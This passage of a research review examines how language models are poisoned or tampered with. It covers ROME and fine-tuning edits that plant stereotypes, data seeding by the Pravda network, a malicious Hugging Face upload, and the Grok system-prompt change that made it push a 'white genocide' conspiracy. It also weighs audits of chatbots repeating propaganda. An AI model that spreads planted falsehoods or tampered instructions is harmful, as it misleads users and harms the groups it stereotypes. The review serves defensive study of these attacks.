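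When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant a sentence about gender in Llama3-8b, the average bias score rose for gender and also for race, religion and sexual orientation. Fine-tuning had similar effects, while adding the sentence to the prompt affected other answers much less. The model still worked in general, since its accuracy on a set of general yes-or-no questions moved only from 62.4% to about 62% after ROME planted a bias. Chen and colleagues call the effect on the model's fairness "catastrophic".

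Their measure of the spread does not support so strong a word. For this part of the study, they counted every answer other than "unknown" as biased. One question describes a woman and a man who were late for a board meeting and asks for the secretary's gender. The answer "male" would count as biased even though it goes against the stereotype. A higher score therefore shows that the model guesses more often, but not that its guesses are more prejudiced.

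An edited model might also guess more simply because each edit replaces "unknown" with the name of a group, which teaches the model to name someone when it should decline. An edit tends to affect inputs that resemble the one it targets, and questions about a secretary or a job applicant have much the same form. The experiment did not include edits that replaced "unknown" with a harmless answer, for example that the pupil in the red coat is the girl. Such edits would have helped to separate a general tendency to guess from a spread of prejudice.

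The results also varied considerably between planted sentences. Chen and colleagues chart the average rises and tabulate the standard deviations, which measure how far the five results lie from their average. After a gender sentence, the standard deviation of Llama3-8b's race score was 11.6 percentage points with ROME and 21.8 with fine-tuning. With only five sentences, the 95% margin of error for the average is roughly 15 points either way for ROME and almost 30 for fine-tuning. In Mistral v0.1, the same standard deviations were 4.3 and 1.8 points, so the choice of sentence mattered less. Each subject had about 25 questions, so one changed answer moves a score by about four points.

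It seems that one planted stereotype can make a small model more likely to guess about people on subjects the attacker never chose. Such guessing is still a fault, because the model has no basis for calling either of two applicants the good candidate. It may also be a problem for the attacker, because a model that guesses about every group is likely to do worse on a standard bias test.

### Side effects of edits with no stereotype in them

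Editing a model can affect what it writes about social groups even when the editor means no harm. In *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) collected 3,516 edits to biographical facts, such as a person's place of birth, native language or gender. They tested five models, all now old. They used three editing methods on GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, and one of the three, MEMIT, on four models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

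They first looked at whether an edit to one person affected facts about other people. In one example, the edit changes the native language of the Dutch-speaking Thomas Joannes Stieltjes to English, and the test asks for Barack Obama's native language. For each person they calculated

D = P(correct answer) − P(alternative answer),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and then subtracted the value of D before the edit from its value afterwards. Suppose the model gives English a probability of 0.60 and Dutch 0.10 for Obama before the edit, and 0.45 and 0.15 after it. D falls from 0.50 to 0.30, so the change is −0.20 and the model has become less sure of the truth.

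When Halevy and colleagues used a method called MEND to edit a random person's citizenship in GPT-J, the model became less confident about the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries. The effect was weaker for citizens of North American countries, whatever their race. The researchers suggest that GPT-J was trained on more North American data and was therefore more confident about those facts.

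The detailed results are more mixed than the abstract, which highlights the loss of confidence about Asian and African people. Fine-tuning did the most damage to facts about people from North America and Europe. After MEMIT edits, confidence fell more for men than for women in Llama 2 and both Mistral models. Even in the most affected model, a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, confidence fell in only 10 of the 30 combinations of racial group and property.

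Changing one fact about a person also affected the models' answers about other facts about them. Before the gender edits, GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of the people whose gender was to be edited. Afterwards, it did so for 7% with MEMIT and 2% with MEND. With MEMIT, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points in Llama 2 but only 6 in its chat version. A person's gender doesn't determine their field of work, so these drops suggest that the models store the two facts together. A wrong field is not necessarily a stereotyped one, so the drops don't show whether the errors followed gender stereotypes.

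The longer texts give more direct evidence of prejudice. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of descriptions that GPT-J had written before and after MEMIT edits. On a scale where zero means no change, sexism scored 0.51 after edits to gender. After one such edit, the model described the physicist Arthur Schawlow as "a female cat". After edits to citizenship, xenophobia scored 0.17, and racism, classism and unprompted mentions of religion rose by smaller but statistically significant amounts. Edits to a person's field of work had no significant effect.

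The source data consisted mainly of white men, so most of the gender edits changed a man into a woman, and most of the citizenship edits moved a European to Asia, the Middle East or Africa. The study therefore can't show whether edits in the opposite direction would produce equally strange text. Some of the descriptions may simply be the output of a damaged model. Still, a publisher who corrects a record, for instance after someone changes their legal gender, could end up with a demeaning description that nobody planted.

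Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found more recently that crudely planted falsehoods disturb unrelated answers. Their finding concerns harmful and dishonest answers in general, so it does not confirm the pattern by race or gender.

### Decisions about other people

A stereotyped recommendation can hurt people who never use the model, such as job applicants, because recruiters often see a model's recommendation before choosing whom to interview. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), researcher Kyra Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review. That review protects applicants only if reviewers notice a biased recommendation and overrule it.

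*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and 16 occupations of high and low status. Participants read a job description and the CVs of five candidates. Two were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men. The fifth was an unqualified man, included to hide the purpose of the study. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that preferred candidates of a particular race.

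*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice, summarises the result: people chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates without the biased system, but chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time when they used it. The 90% figure describes the strongest effect, not the typical one. Wilson said that people were willing to accept the system's bias unless it was obvious. If so, an attacker would do better to plant a moderate preference than a blatant one.

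A rejected candidate loses the job whether or not the recruiter's own views have changed. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that discrimination against candidates goes together with a loss of autonomy for the person meant to decide. The experiment supports this, though it only simulated hiring decisions.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with AI recommendations. Recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the bias. Both effects occurred whether the recommendations appeared alone or with short character descriptions that GPT-3.5 supplied to justify them.

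The reversal makes it unlikely that the advice worked only by bringing out prejudices participants already had. They seem to have followed whatever advice they were shown. This is bad for the people they judge, but it leaves open whether the participants' own attitudes changed.

### Whether the bias stays with the user

To find out whether users have absorbed a bias, a researcher has to test them without the system. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, did this with an invented disease. Participants looked at images of tissue with dark and light cells and decided which colour was more common. Mostly dark tissue meant that the patient was ill for half of the participants, and mostly light tissue did for the rest.

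A fictitious AI system labelled each of 60 images as positive or negative. It was right about 50 of them but wrong about the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. People could classify these ten without help. In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who worked alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten, while those who used the system misclassified 2.21.

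The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a phase without the system. The table gives the error rates for the images the system always got wrong.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

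In the second experiment, the error rate was 29 percentage points higher in the group with the system than in the group without it. The gap was still 13 points once the system was gone. In the third experiment, the error rate hardly fell when people lost the system. Participants who had first practised alone made as many errors as the others once the system began to advise them.

The mistake also spread to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never labelled. In the second experiment, people who had used the system classified an average of 2.91 out of five such images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.15 for people who had always worked alone. In the third, the averages were 3.72 for people who had already used the system and 2.65 for those who had not yet used it.

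This happened even though 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed mistakes in the recommendations. Individual results varied widely around the averages, as many participants made few errors while others followed the system almost every time.

Vicente and Matute write that biased recommendations can influence behaviour "in the long term", but their participants did the second phase right after the first, with no later follow-up. The task also had nothing to do with social groups. Someone who picks up a wrong rule about coloured cells may have no reason to doubt it, whereas most people already hold views about women or ethnic minorities that could make them more or less receptive to a model's suggestions.

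The effect seems repeatable. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran the task again with 175 students. Those who were told nothing about the system's accuracy got 29% of the critical images wrong with its help and 19% wrong immediately afterwards without it. No group worked alone throughout, so the experiment can't show how many of the later errors came from the system.

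In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) distinguished learning from copying in a different way. Participants looked at 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the group was more sad or more happy. They saw an AI system's answer only after giving their own. The AI called 65% of the groups more sad, though only half were. Any change in participants' first answers to later groups must therefore have come from what they had learned earlier.

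Before using the AI system, participants called 49.9% of the groups sad. The average rose to 56.3% while they worked with it, and reached 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who saw other humans' answers showed no significant change, partly because those answers were less biased. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI system was a person, the participants still picked up its bias, but less of it.

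In another task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. A biased algorithm overestimated the share by about 25 points, and people who worked with it went from overestimating by 0.6 points to 2.7, so they picked up only a small part of its error. An accurate algorithm improved people's estimates, and they believed it had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally. So users may misjudge how much a biased system has affected them.

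Glickman and Sharot also tested a social stereotype, using Stable Diffusion, a real image generator that nobody had tampered with. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing the pictures, which were shown three at a time for a second and a half. The share choosing a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. Among people who saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

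A rise of six percentage points after such short exposure is notable, and a widely used generator produces many pictures. But the question was about who is likely to hold a job, and someone could change their answer without thinking any less of women or Black people as managers. Glickman and Sharot say they don't know how long the change lasts.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the team had configured to argue for one side, much as a tampered system prompt would. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards.

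Two later experiments with 2,582 people, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, also found a shift in attitudes in a survey after the task. The assistant suggested biased ways to complete sentences. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Chatbots usually give much longer answers, which may have more influence. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites research in which AI suggestions influenced opinions most when they were whole paragraphs.

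These results come closer to showing a change of attitude than a copied hiring recommendation does, but people surveyed right after the task may partly have wanted to agree with what they had just written. The assistants' arguments were also about policies and technology, not the character or ability of a social group. To show that a planted stereotype had a lasting effect on users, a researcher would need to measure their attitudes to the stereotyped group before the conversations and again weeks later, and compare them with the attitudes of people who used the unaltered model.

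## How tampered answers reach the public

In experiments on biased assistants, researchers give the system directly to participants, but an attacker has to find a way to reach people who don't know about the tampering. The attacker can upload an altered model for others to build on, change the instructions of a chatbot that already has users, or publish web pages with false information for chatbots to use.

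### Altered copies in model repositories

Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, the repository where Huynh and Hardouin put PoisonGPT. The uploader decides what the file contains, and Hugging Face can remove the file once someone finds a problem.

Most people who use a downloaded model never see the repository it came from. Suppose a small firm wants a chatbot for its customers. Its developer searches the repository, perhaps starting from the list of popular models, and picks one that will run on the firm's computers. This is often a compressed copy a third party made from the original. The developer fetches the model by name with a line of code, adds a system prompt and connects it to a chat window with the firm's logo. The customers can't tell which copy is running, and the developer may not know what happened to it before it was uploaded.

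The chain can also be longer, because people retrain a copy and upload it under a new name, and others then build on that version. In April 2026, someone uploaded a file called "Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF". The name indicates a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, retrained on answers from Anthropic's Claude and then converted to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. A developer who uses such a file has to trust that each step was done as described. The upload also contained malware, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

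HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, was mainly reporting on a fake copy of Privacy Filter, a model that OpenAI had published. The impostor used the account name "Open-OSS" and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to run a script. On Windows computers, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer identified the fake model on 7 May 2026, and Hugging Face took it down.

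By then the fake had reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the fake, 504 were named with a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 with an adjective, a noun and four digits. The other ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer did not break down the downloads similarly, so the number of real victims is unknown.

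The 244,000 downloads therefore don't show how many people an impostor can fool. Even a download count that no one had manipulated would be a poor measure of reach, because a server that fetches the model each time it restarts adds to the count without adding a user. The case does show that an impostor can get a fake to the top of a list that developers use to find models, at least for some hours.

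Malware is also easier to find than a planted falsehood. Security software can recognise code that steals passwords, and the fake Privacy Filter needed its victims to run a suspicious script. A model with a planted falsehood causes harm when people use it as intended, and the computer it runs on behaves normally.

If a developer fine-tunes the model before releasing a product, the falsehood reaches users only if it persists through the extra training. Zhang and colleagues' planted answers did persist, but the language-switching trigger in Souly and colleagues' study slowly weakened. Both teams planted their changes through training data, so these results don't show whether a direct edit like PoisonGPT's would last. If a firm only adds a system prompt, its customers get the altered weights unchanged.

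Neither PoisonGPT nor the fake Privacy Filter is a case of a planted falsehood reaching the users of a real product. PoisonGPT contained a planted falsehood but had hardly any downloads. The fake Privacy Filter, though displayed prominently on the site, contained none.

### A changed live service

A chatbot's operator already has an audience, and any employee who can edit the system prompt can reach that whole audience at once.

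On 14 May 2025, someone tampered with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of an organised campaign of killing. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked for the statistics of Gunnar Henderson, a Baltimore Orioles player. Grok answered and then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers in South Africa.

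Two days later, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed the bot to give "a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies and values, the company said. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

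xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without a review. It would also set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* noted that the company didn't name the person responsible or disclose exactly what had changed. Grok wrote that it had been instructed to accept the story as real and to reflect it in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". This fits what users saw, but chatbots often make up explanations for their own behaviour. The public therefore has only xAI's account of how the change came about.

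Users noticed because Grok's replies were off topic. Someone asking about baseball could see that an answer about farm attacks in South Africa was out of place, even without knowing anything about the country. The replies were also public on X, so people could collect dozens of them and see the pattern, whereas in a private chat each user would have seen only one strange answer.

A change that affected only answers about its own topic would have been much harder to spot. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a day, and one question in a thousand is about attacks on South African farms. An instruction that inserts the false story into one reply in a hundred, whatever the subject, affects 10,000 replies, and about 9,990 of those go to people who asked about something else. An instruction that applies only to questions about farm attacks affects at most 1,000 replies, each of which looks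 like an answer to the question.

The second version reaches fewer people, but those people were looking for the information. To notice anything wrong, they would have to know the facts already or compare the answer with another source. Even then, they could easily take the problem for an ordinary mistake or a bias the model had picked up in training.

It is hard to tell whether tampering caused an answer that stays on topic. Around the time of the 14 May change, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) was published, xAI had not said whether the reply was connected to that change. Outsiders could not tell either, because they could not see the prompt.

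xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, after Grok briefly censored certain sources, as Engadget mentions. An answer with sources left out reads like any other answer. Later in 2025 xAI reversed further changes to Grok's prompt because the chatbot had given racist replies. That is comparable in its effects, but an instruction can produce racist answers that nobody was aiming for, and without an intention to mislead it isn't tampering.

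Publishing the prompt lets outsiders look for such changes, provided the service is running the published version. It wouldn't reveal a change to the weights.

### Seeding the web for chatbots

A web publisher controls only its own pages, and chatbot companies decide which pages to train on and which to retrieve. If several companies use the same page, it could reach more people than any one chatbot does. A chatbot that retrieves a page often lists the address, so a careful user can see where a claim came from, but users see no trace of a page that a developer used for training.

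Researchers have paid most attention to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and it published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages. That is about 10,000 a day. The sites only copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains. Hardly anyone reads them; The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site.

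The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, concluded from this that the network was probably meant for machines. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), named the tactic "LLM grooming". About a week later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, went further. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard described the network as deliberately trying to affect chatbots' answers about the news.

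That is a reasonable guess about the motive, but it rests on the volume of text and the lack of readers. A contractor paid by the article, or trying to climb the search rankings, might produce much the same thing.

### The leaked plans

Better evidence of intent came in spring 2026, when files from the Social Design Agency leaked to the Estonian outlet Delfi. The agency is a Moscow firm under American, British and EU sanctions for its work on Kremlin influence campaigns. One file, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects, including plans to build two copies of Wikipedia, one for Germany and one for Armenia. The agency planned to edit articles in the copies to suit Russia and promote them in search engines.

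In the English translation on Khodorkovsky's blog, *Projects 2026*, each of the file's two projects also includes "training" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with a target of 500 per month. The quotation marks are in the translation, and the file doesn't explain the word. The agency can't have meant training in the technical sense, because it has no access to the weights of commercial chatbots. It may have meant getting the articles into search results, or showing them to chatbots in conversation, which would have little or no effect on the answers other people get.

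The German database held over 200,000 pages and the Armenian one over 50,000, but the agency planned to edit only 100 articles a month in each. At that rate, editing all the German pages would take more than 160 years. The unedited pages would presumably be ordinary encyclopedia text, which makes the site look genuine.

Baker and Bengani (2026), in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, reported on 73 of the leaked files for Bloomberg and checked what they could. European officials and researchers told them they believed the files were genuine. Old internet records confirmed that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed, almost all at the same Russian address. However, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*, point out that many files have no clear author, so some of the plans may have come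 from the Russian presidential administration or elsewhere.

Part of the Armenian plan seems to have gone ahead. Baker and Bengani found three sites, all registered in January 2026, with Russian-language pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. On one, the article about the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the dissolution of the Soviet Union. The hosting company suspended all three sites on 9 June. Two days earlier, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target of the agency's false stories in Armenia, had decisively won an election.

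The leak is strong evidence that someone in Moscow wanted to influence chatbots through web pages, but it contains no evidence that they succeeded. The agency wrote the figures in it for the officials who approved its funding. Russian influence operators have often exaggerated their impact to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*.

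Russia is not the only country to try this. In August 2026 the Guardian reported on a website that posed as an American think tank and published more than half a million words in nine days to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026). Here too, only the publishing and the payment are documented.

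### From web page to training data

A web page has to be in a developer's training data before it can affect a model's weights. In April 2026 the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, published *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit of Common Crawl. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use, especially those outside the largest companies.

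The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so all 40,000 together would make up only 0.002% of a single release. Even that share could do harm, since Alber and colleagues measured an effect from false medical text at 0.001%. But their articles covered one subject, whereas Pravda's pages cover everything in the news, and developers discard much of Common Crawl before training.

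DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta that had not yet been trained to be a chatbot. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most of Pravda's articles existed.

DFRLab tested the model on older propaganda by giving it the opening sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word the rest of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model also reproduced most of a press release from Chinese state television about a documentary on the Iraq war.

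In the same test, Llama could not continue articles from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian campaign Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages during 2023. DFRLab takes this as proof that a page in the archive doesn't always end up in a model. Developers do filter the archive, but the test can't show that these pages were left out, because models can recite only a small part of what they train on, mostly passages that occurred many times. Llama may have trained on each Doppelgänger page once and learned something from it without memorising the wording.

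A model can also recite an article without believing it, in Slocum and colleagues' loose sense of the word. It may continue RT's text from the first sentence but still answer, when a user asks about the laboratories, that the story is false. The audit therefore supports the claim that state propaganda has entered at least one major model's training data, but not DFRLab's prediction that Pravda's pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. The 250-document study, which DFRLab also cites, doesn't support that prediction either, because it planted no false claims.

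There is other evidence that training data can carry a government's views into a model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concludes from six studies that government control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. Messing, a co-author, later tested newer models and found that they completed phrases from state-coordinated media at substantially higher rates than the paper's models did. Some of these outlets, which write for human readers, supply much of the news in their language. A seeding campaign has to compete with all the other text on its subject, so it may not have the same influence.

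Some developers now remove such material from their training data. The makers of TildeOpen, for example, excluded the Pravda domains and other sites under EU sanctions.

### How often chatbots repeat seeded claims

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, which tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network and found that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, chose obscure questions, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

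The researchers ran their own test on 22 April 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, all now superseded. They asked each chatbot 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and about two-thirds of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, almost all of them from Copilot. Of those 34, four used the link to support the falsehood, about a third treated the Pravda site as one side in a set of conflicting reports, and only one identified it as a source of disinformation.

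In September 2026, the Armenian news outlet CivilNet tested newer chatbots on seven false stories from the campaign before the June election (Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan, 2026, *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*). It asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude about the stories in Armenian, Russian and English, and collected 504 answers. A third of the answers were to neutral questions, and 7.2% of that third contained direct propaganda.

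That average covers stories with very different error rates. Of the 12 bad answers to neutral questions, 11 were about whether world-famous artists had criticised Pashinyan. In March 2026, faked videos had shown the rock singers Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth criticising him. The chatbots gave 24 answers to neutral questions about each story, so they were wrong about the artists 46% of the time. They were wrong once in 144 answers about the other six stories.

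It's not clear that the faked videos caused those mistakes. In the examples from Hovhannisyan and colleagues, the chatbots named other people, such as the Armenian-American singer Serj Tankian, for whom the researchers could find no such criticism. A chatbot repeating the planted story would probably name Mustaine or Filth, whereas one that made up a plausible example of a famous Armenian critic would produce this kind of answer. The question is also so broad that a single remark by any well-known artist would make "yes" correct.

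CivilNet also asked questions with a false premise, such as why Europe was helping to rig Armenia's elections. These produced propaganda in 4.2% of answers, a lower rate than for the neutral questions. Hovhannisyan and colleagues suggest that an openly false premise is easier for a model to recognise. But with about 170 answers of each kind, the difference is only five answers, which could easily come from the one story about artists.

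The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, and collected 3,000 answers. According to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six answers supported or reinforced the foundation's claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and only 52% clearly refuted them. In one answer, a model from the French company Mistral confirmed a claim that senior Ukrainian officials were involved in mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

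The highest figure comes from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites and had little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, but this count includes answers that also questioned it. When GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from saying, with no caveat, that Russia had taken the village to saying that there was no evidence for it.

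In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) describe a much larger audit that they published in *PNAS* in December. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions drawn from propaganda agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the share was even lower for questions drawn from ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view also challenged it.

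| Audit | What the questions were about | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, tested April 2025 | Mostly very specific false claims | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | Supporting or reinforcing the claim | About 17% |
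| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | Seven false stories about Armenia, in neutral wording | Direct propaganda | 7.2% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even to question it | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI, same answers | The same claims | Presenting the claim as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Thousands of questions drawn from propaganda | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

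Much of the variation between the audits' results comes from the choice of questions and the definition of a bad answer. GDI's figure for Claude falls from about 70% to 20% when one counts only the claims Claude presented as true. The audits also tested different models and came out over 21 months, so the table can't show whether chatbots are getting better or worse.

For an ordinary user with a question about Ukraine, Greene and Shapiro's result is the best guide, because they asked thousands of questions and did not pick them by hand. *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, the preprint of their study, criticises earlier audits for small samples and opaque methods, and that criticism applies to most of the studies in the table. But their average is a poor guide to any one falsehood. An average of 7% can include a story that chatbots get wrong almost half the time,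 and someone who seeds the web with false stories doesn't need most of them to work.

### Deliberate seeding or missing sources

NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project see a deliberate campaign, and NewsGuard's audit seemed to show that it was working. Alyukov and colleagues think that most of what such audits find is instead caused by what they call data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a user asks about such a topic, the chatbot uses poor sources because its search finds nothing better.

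Their main evidence is which questions drew Pravda citations. Three of their 13 questions concerned well-known claims that reputable media had debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. None of the 96 answers to those questions cited a Pravda site. All 34 citations were in answers to the other ten questions. They had taken five of these from NewsGuard, and the other five closely matched particular Pravda stories. They argue that if seeding had worked generally, the citations would have appeared across all types of question.

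The argument has a gap, because a network that succeeded in planting its stories would also show up mainly on questions that match those stories. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids on purpose, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. That is a fair point about Pravda, but it doesn't apply to a campaign that invents its own stories.

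Anyone who makes up an event also creates a data void. Mainstream outlets had not reported that Russia had taken Volnoye because, as GDI says, it hadn't happened, and journalists rarely report that something has not happened. GDI therefore treats voids as something hostile states can create as well as exploit. Lawfare similarly says that a story spread through enough fringe outlets can fill a void so thoroughly that chatbots reinforce it.

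The two explanations are compatible, since one is about why the false pages exist and the other is about why a chatbot relies on them. Leaked plans or payments can reveal a publisher's intentions, whatever the chatbots answer. To find out what caused a false answer, researchers have to change one condition at a time and see whether the answer changes.

If seeded pages cause a false answer, it should become less common when the chatbot can't retrieve them. GDI tested this with Claude by excluding 191 sites. Pages from these sites came up in the searches for 30 of 34 matched answers without the exclusion, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to prove much. If a larger test gave the same result, it would mean the claims were also reaching Claude some other way, perhaps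 through other sites that quoted the same Russian officials.

For the opposite test, a news organisation could fill the void by publishing an accurate report on a claim that nobody had checked, while the seeded pages stayed online. If the false answers then disappeared, the lack of good sources would have been a necessary part of the cause. If they persisted, the number of false pages would look more important.

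*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO research centre in Riga, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during the 2026 Latvian election. If a campaign had stepped up its work before the vote, citations of sources owned or influenced by hostile states should have increased, but they did not. Most of these citations were of openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were of Pravda. The researchers mainly blame the way the assistants choose sources rather than coordinated interference.

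Their results don't fit the data-void explanation either, since the assistants cited hostile sources most often on well-documented topics. But citing a hostile source doesn't make an answer false, and the answers in the Latvian study were generally factual. An assistant may, for example, cite a Russian ministry for what the ministry itself announced. The study is good evidence against a large Pravda effect on that election, but weaker evidence about how assistants answer questions about invented events.

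None of these tests shows whether chatbots learn false stories from their training data. To find out, researchers would have to switch off the chatbot's web search and compare models trained before and after a false story appeared. If only the later models repeat the story, they must have learned it in training, although the comparison wouldn't show whether it came from the seeded pages or from news reports about them. The cleanest test would compare two models trained identically, except that one's training data included the Pravda pages and the other's didn't. TildeOpen was trained without those pages, but it differs from other models in too many other ways to serve as half of that pair.

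Knowing the cause would not show how many people are affected, because the researchers who ran these audits wrote or generated the questions themselves. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots. The companies could also count how often known seeded sites contributed to answers to real users.

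## How far people trust model answers and whether they check them

A user who gets a false answer from a chatbot may still doubt it, check it or ignore it. People's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it, so researchers measure the two separately. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), they usually measure trust by asking people how far they trust the system, and reliance by recording how often people agree with it and how accurate their final answers are.

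*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can follow a chatbot's advice even when they doubt it. One participant in the experiment had to set up a firewall, the software that controls which network connections a computer accepts, for the first time. She followed a chatbot's instructions, though she wrote that she had "little confidence in their correctness". The researchers had altered the chatbot to give bad advice, and her doubts did not protect the computer because she followed the advice anyway.

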